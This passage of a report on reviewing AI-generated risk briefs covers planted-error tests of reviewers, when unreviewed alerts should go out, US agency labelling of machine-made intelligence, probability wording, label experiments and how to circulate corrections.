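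The reviewer shouldn't be the person who wrote the requirement or edited the draft, and needs the authority to hold back an item even when a director is waiting for it. The same review has to apply to special requests. Daily briefs follow a routine, but a document that someone needs within hours to defend a recent decision can easily bypass review, as the report in Birmingham did.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

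If a reviewer changes almost nothing, the tool may be excellent or the reviewer may have stopped checking its output. The team can't tell which from the approval log, but it can find out by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

Airports insert pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags that screeners check, partly because people miss things they rarely see. In an experiment with artificial luggage images, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Serious errors in a good brief are rare too, so reviewers may become less alert as the tool improves.

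The copper buyer could plant one error a day among the items under review, such as a changed number, an invented event, a vote to reopen a railway reported as the reopening itself, or a sentence that swaps attacker and victim. Reviewers should know that these tests take place but not when. The software must automatically block the altered item from release, because a planted error that reached a director would be worse than most real errors.

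Suppose the reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors in a month, a rate of 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 46% to 88%, so the team shouldn't read much into a small change the next month. If the reviewer also caught seven real errors, there were probably about ten in total, and about three reached readers. This assumes the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is optimistic because people tend to plant errors they can imagine.

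The team should also count the sound items that the reviewer wrongly stops. If management uses the results to punish people, reviewers will protect themselves by objecting to everything. A low score is more often a reason to cut the reviewer's workload than to punish the reviewer. Occasionally, a test should remove a serious item from the shortlist instead of altering one. Most reviewers who have only the shortlist will fail that test, and their failure may help persuade managers to pay for other sources.

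### Alerts that can't wait for a reviewer

At three in the morning there may be nobody to review an alert. Whether it should go out anyway depends on what a delay would cost and what a false alarm would cost. Sending it at once is better when:

p × D > (1 − p) × c × F

Here p is the probability that the alert is right, D is the loss from waiting if it is right, F is the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and c is the share of false alerts that a review would catch. The formula assumes that reviewers never block a true alert. If they sometimes do, the case for sending an alert at once is stronger.

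Suppose an alert reports that a port has closed, and it is 70% likely to be right. Waiting half an hour for a review would cost $2,000 if the port has closed, while rerouting trucks for nothing would cost $40,000. If a review catches 80% of false alerts, the expected cost of waiting is $1,400 and the expected saving is $9,600, so the alert should wait. An alert about shooting near a hotel where three employees are staying should go out immediately, because telling them to stay indoors for an hour would do little harm if the alert is false and could save their lives if it is true.

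The team should do this calculation beforehand for each type of alert, because nobody will do it when an alert arrives at night. Alerts exempt from review should recommend only actions that cause little disruption and can be reversed, such as staying indoors or phoning a local manager. They should go to people who can act on them, not to the whole board, and begin with "selected by software, not yet reviewed". Somebody then has to check each alert within a fixed time and send the result to the same people.

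Military practice offers support for both lighter and closer human review. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the Pentagon's revised principles envisage AI starting an action while a person monitors it, whereas previously a person took the first step. But Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, while director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said a person may need to double-check the model's work on warning, targeting and the safety of navigation. His caution makes more sense for a warning that could lead to a missile launch than for one that would only keep three people in a hotel.

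### What US agencies tell their readers

The NGA analyses satellite images and maps. In 2025, Whitworth announced that it had begun putting a standard notice, "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), on products that no person had worked on, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. These products circulate at the highest levels of government, and Whitworth argued that commanders, the defence secretary and the president need to know how the products were made so that they can ask further questions.

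The notice includes a matrix that shows which steps a machine performed, such as interpreting the image or sending out the product. Software fills it in from the details of each product. The agency hasn't published the template, so outsiders can't judge how clear it is. But the principle suits a risk brief well, because the risk is different when AI selects the items and an analyst writes the text than when those roles are reversed, and a single "made with AI" label wouldn't show which had happened.

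The CIA has gone further in using AI but has disclosed less about labelling. In April 2026, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that it was written with no human involvement. The report's subject, its readers and any label it carried aren't public.

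Ellis also announced AI "coworkers" for the agency's analysis software, which Semafor reported would arrive within two years. They would help to draft key judgements, compare drafts with the agency's standards, and sort and flag trends for analysts. Ellis said they wouldn't do the analysts' thinking. That boundary may be hard to keep, because sorting determines what an analyst reads and drafting a judgement is often the hardest thinking in a report.

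CIA Director Ratcliffe (2026), in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, argues for accepting some of this risk because a risk-free approach to new technology doesn't exist and rivals won't wait for one. The agency often used to take three years or more to buy and approve a new system, by which time the technology was out of date. Ratcliffe wants officers to "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct", while people still decide which path to follow.

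Writing in the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier shares Ratcliffe's urgency and warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that US intelligence could become obsolete before it notices. In the same journal, Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers rely on a service to observe the world and interpret what it observes. When that service in turn delegates part of the work to a model, the decision-makers may not know.

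Ratcliffe is right that delay has drawbacks, and a company that still sorts the news by hand may be missing more than a flawed tool would. But an organisation can't fix mistakes it doesn't know about, so one that adopts AI quickly needs sampling, planted errors and corrections more than one that moves slowly.

### What a leader's page should carry

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the US standard for analytic writing, gives agencies a common scale for how likely something is.

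| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1% to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5% to 20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20% to 45% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45% to 55% |
| Likely, probable | 55% to 80% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80% to 95% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95% to 99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. They might call a strike "likely" with low confidence because the only evidence is one radio report.

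The bands are wide, so a company should print the number alongside the word. In the earlier calibration example, events in Latin America happened 40% of the time when the tool gave them 20%. "Unlikely" covers both figures, so a leader who saw only the word would not know that the estimate had been corrected.

For the railway blockade, the entry on a leader's page might look like this.

| Part | Text |
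|---|---|
| Judgement | The blockade is likely to continue after Friday's vote (about 70%). |
| Confidence | Low. The evidence is one radio report and one newspaper interview. |
| Dissent | The local manager expects a settlement on Friday because the company has improved its offer. |
| Coverage gap | The tool has collected nothing from two of five Juliaca outlets since Wednesday. |
| How it was made | AI selected and summarised the reports. An analyst checked both sources and wrote the judgement. |
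| Correction | Yesterday's brief said the railway would reopen on Friday. The source reported only a vote. |

The six lines take less than a minute to read. Only judgements that could affect a decision need all six, and many won't have a dissent or a correction. A dissent should give the person's reason, because a director can't weigh "some analysts disagree". It should also come from somebody with different information or a different argument. Disagreement between two AI agents running on the same model is much weaker evidence of real doubt.

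When space is short, teams are most likely to drop the coverage line, but it is the only line that can show a leader that news is missing. The software can generate it from the collection logs, but an analyst should choose which gaps matter, because a list of 300 silent websites would not help a leader.

### Do labels change readers' judgement?

Experiments on the public suggest that a simple AI label does little good. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or a machine had written it. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. People apparently assumed that "AI-generated" meant no person had supervised the work, which supports the NGA's choice to show who or what performed each step.

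Gallegos and colleagues (2025) found no such loss of trust. They gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted opinions by almost ten percentage points on average. Most participants believed the label identifying the writer as an AI or a human expert, but the label did not significantly affect how persuasive the message was or how accurate they thought it was.

The two results differ, perhaps because a headline gives readers little to judge except its label, while a policy message contains arguments. A brief falls somewhere in between. Neither study tested executives with money at stake, so a company should test its labels on its own managers.

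A useful test measures whether a label helps readers tell good items from bad ones. Thirty managers could each read 12 short items, half of them accurate and half with a planted error, and mark which ones they would rely on. The labels would be rotated so that each item appears under each label equally often.

| Label | Accurate items relied on | Faulty items relied on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 70% |
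| "AI-generated" | 70% | 55% |
| "AI summary of one radio report, not confirmed" where that applies, otherwise "analyst checked two sources" | 85% | 40% |

The general label makes managers more suspicious of every item but no better at spotting the faulty ones. The specific label cuts reliance on faulty items by 30 points and doesn't change reliance on accurate ones. Each figure is based on 60 answers, so a difference of 15 points could be chance, but one of 30 almost certainly isn't. The specific label works here only because the weakly sourced items are also the faulty ones. If the errors were in items that an analyst had checked, the label would make readers trust those faulty items more.

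The managers should learn afterwards which items were false. The team could repeat the test a few months later, since people may stop reading a notice that appears on every page.

### Sending corrections to everyone who read the error

A false statement can spread after release. In the Birmingham case, inaccurate statements from a police letter of 10 October reappeared in the report of 24 October. One officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on that report. Correcting only the letter would have left the later versions in circulation.

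The provenance record already lists who received each brief. A correction should go to all of them through the same channel, with the original sentence, the corrected one and the decisions the change might affect. If the copper buyer has already booked a Saturday train, someone should phone. Recipients also forward briefs, so the notice should ask them to pass the correction on. Sending briefs as links instead of attachments helps corrections reach these other readers because the linked page can show the corrected text, but readers may be unable to open it during an outage.

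The correction also has to be made in the tool's archive. Otherwise, an agent may retrieve the sentence about the railway reopening next month and treat it as established fact. Someone has to mark the sentence as withdrawn and check which later briefs relied on it.

Late corrections have some value too. In February 2026, the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 reports from the previous decade or so that, in its director's view, fell short of its standards and weren't politically independent. The case didn't involve AI, and others may dispute the director's view. The oldest of the three reports the agency released dates from January 2015. The announcement doesn't mention any effort to tell that report's original readers, many of whom will have changed jobs in the eleven years since. A company can usually reach its readers the same day, while they can still change their plans.
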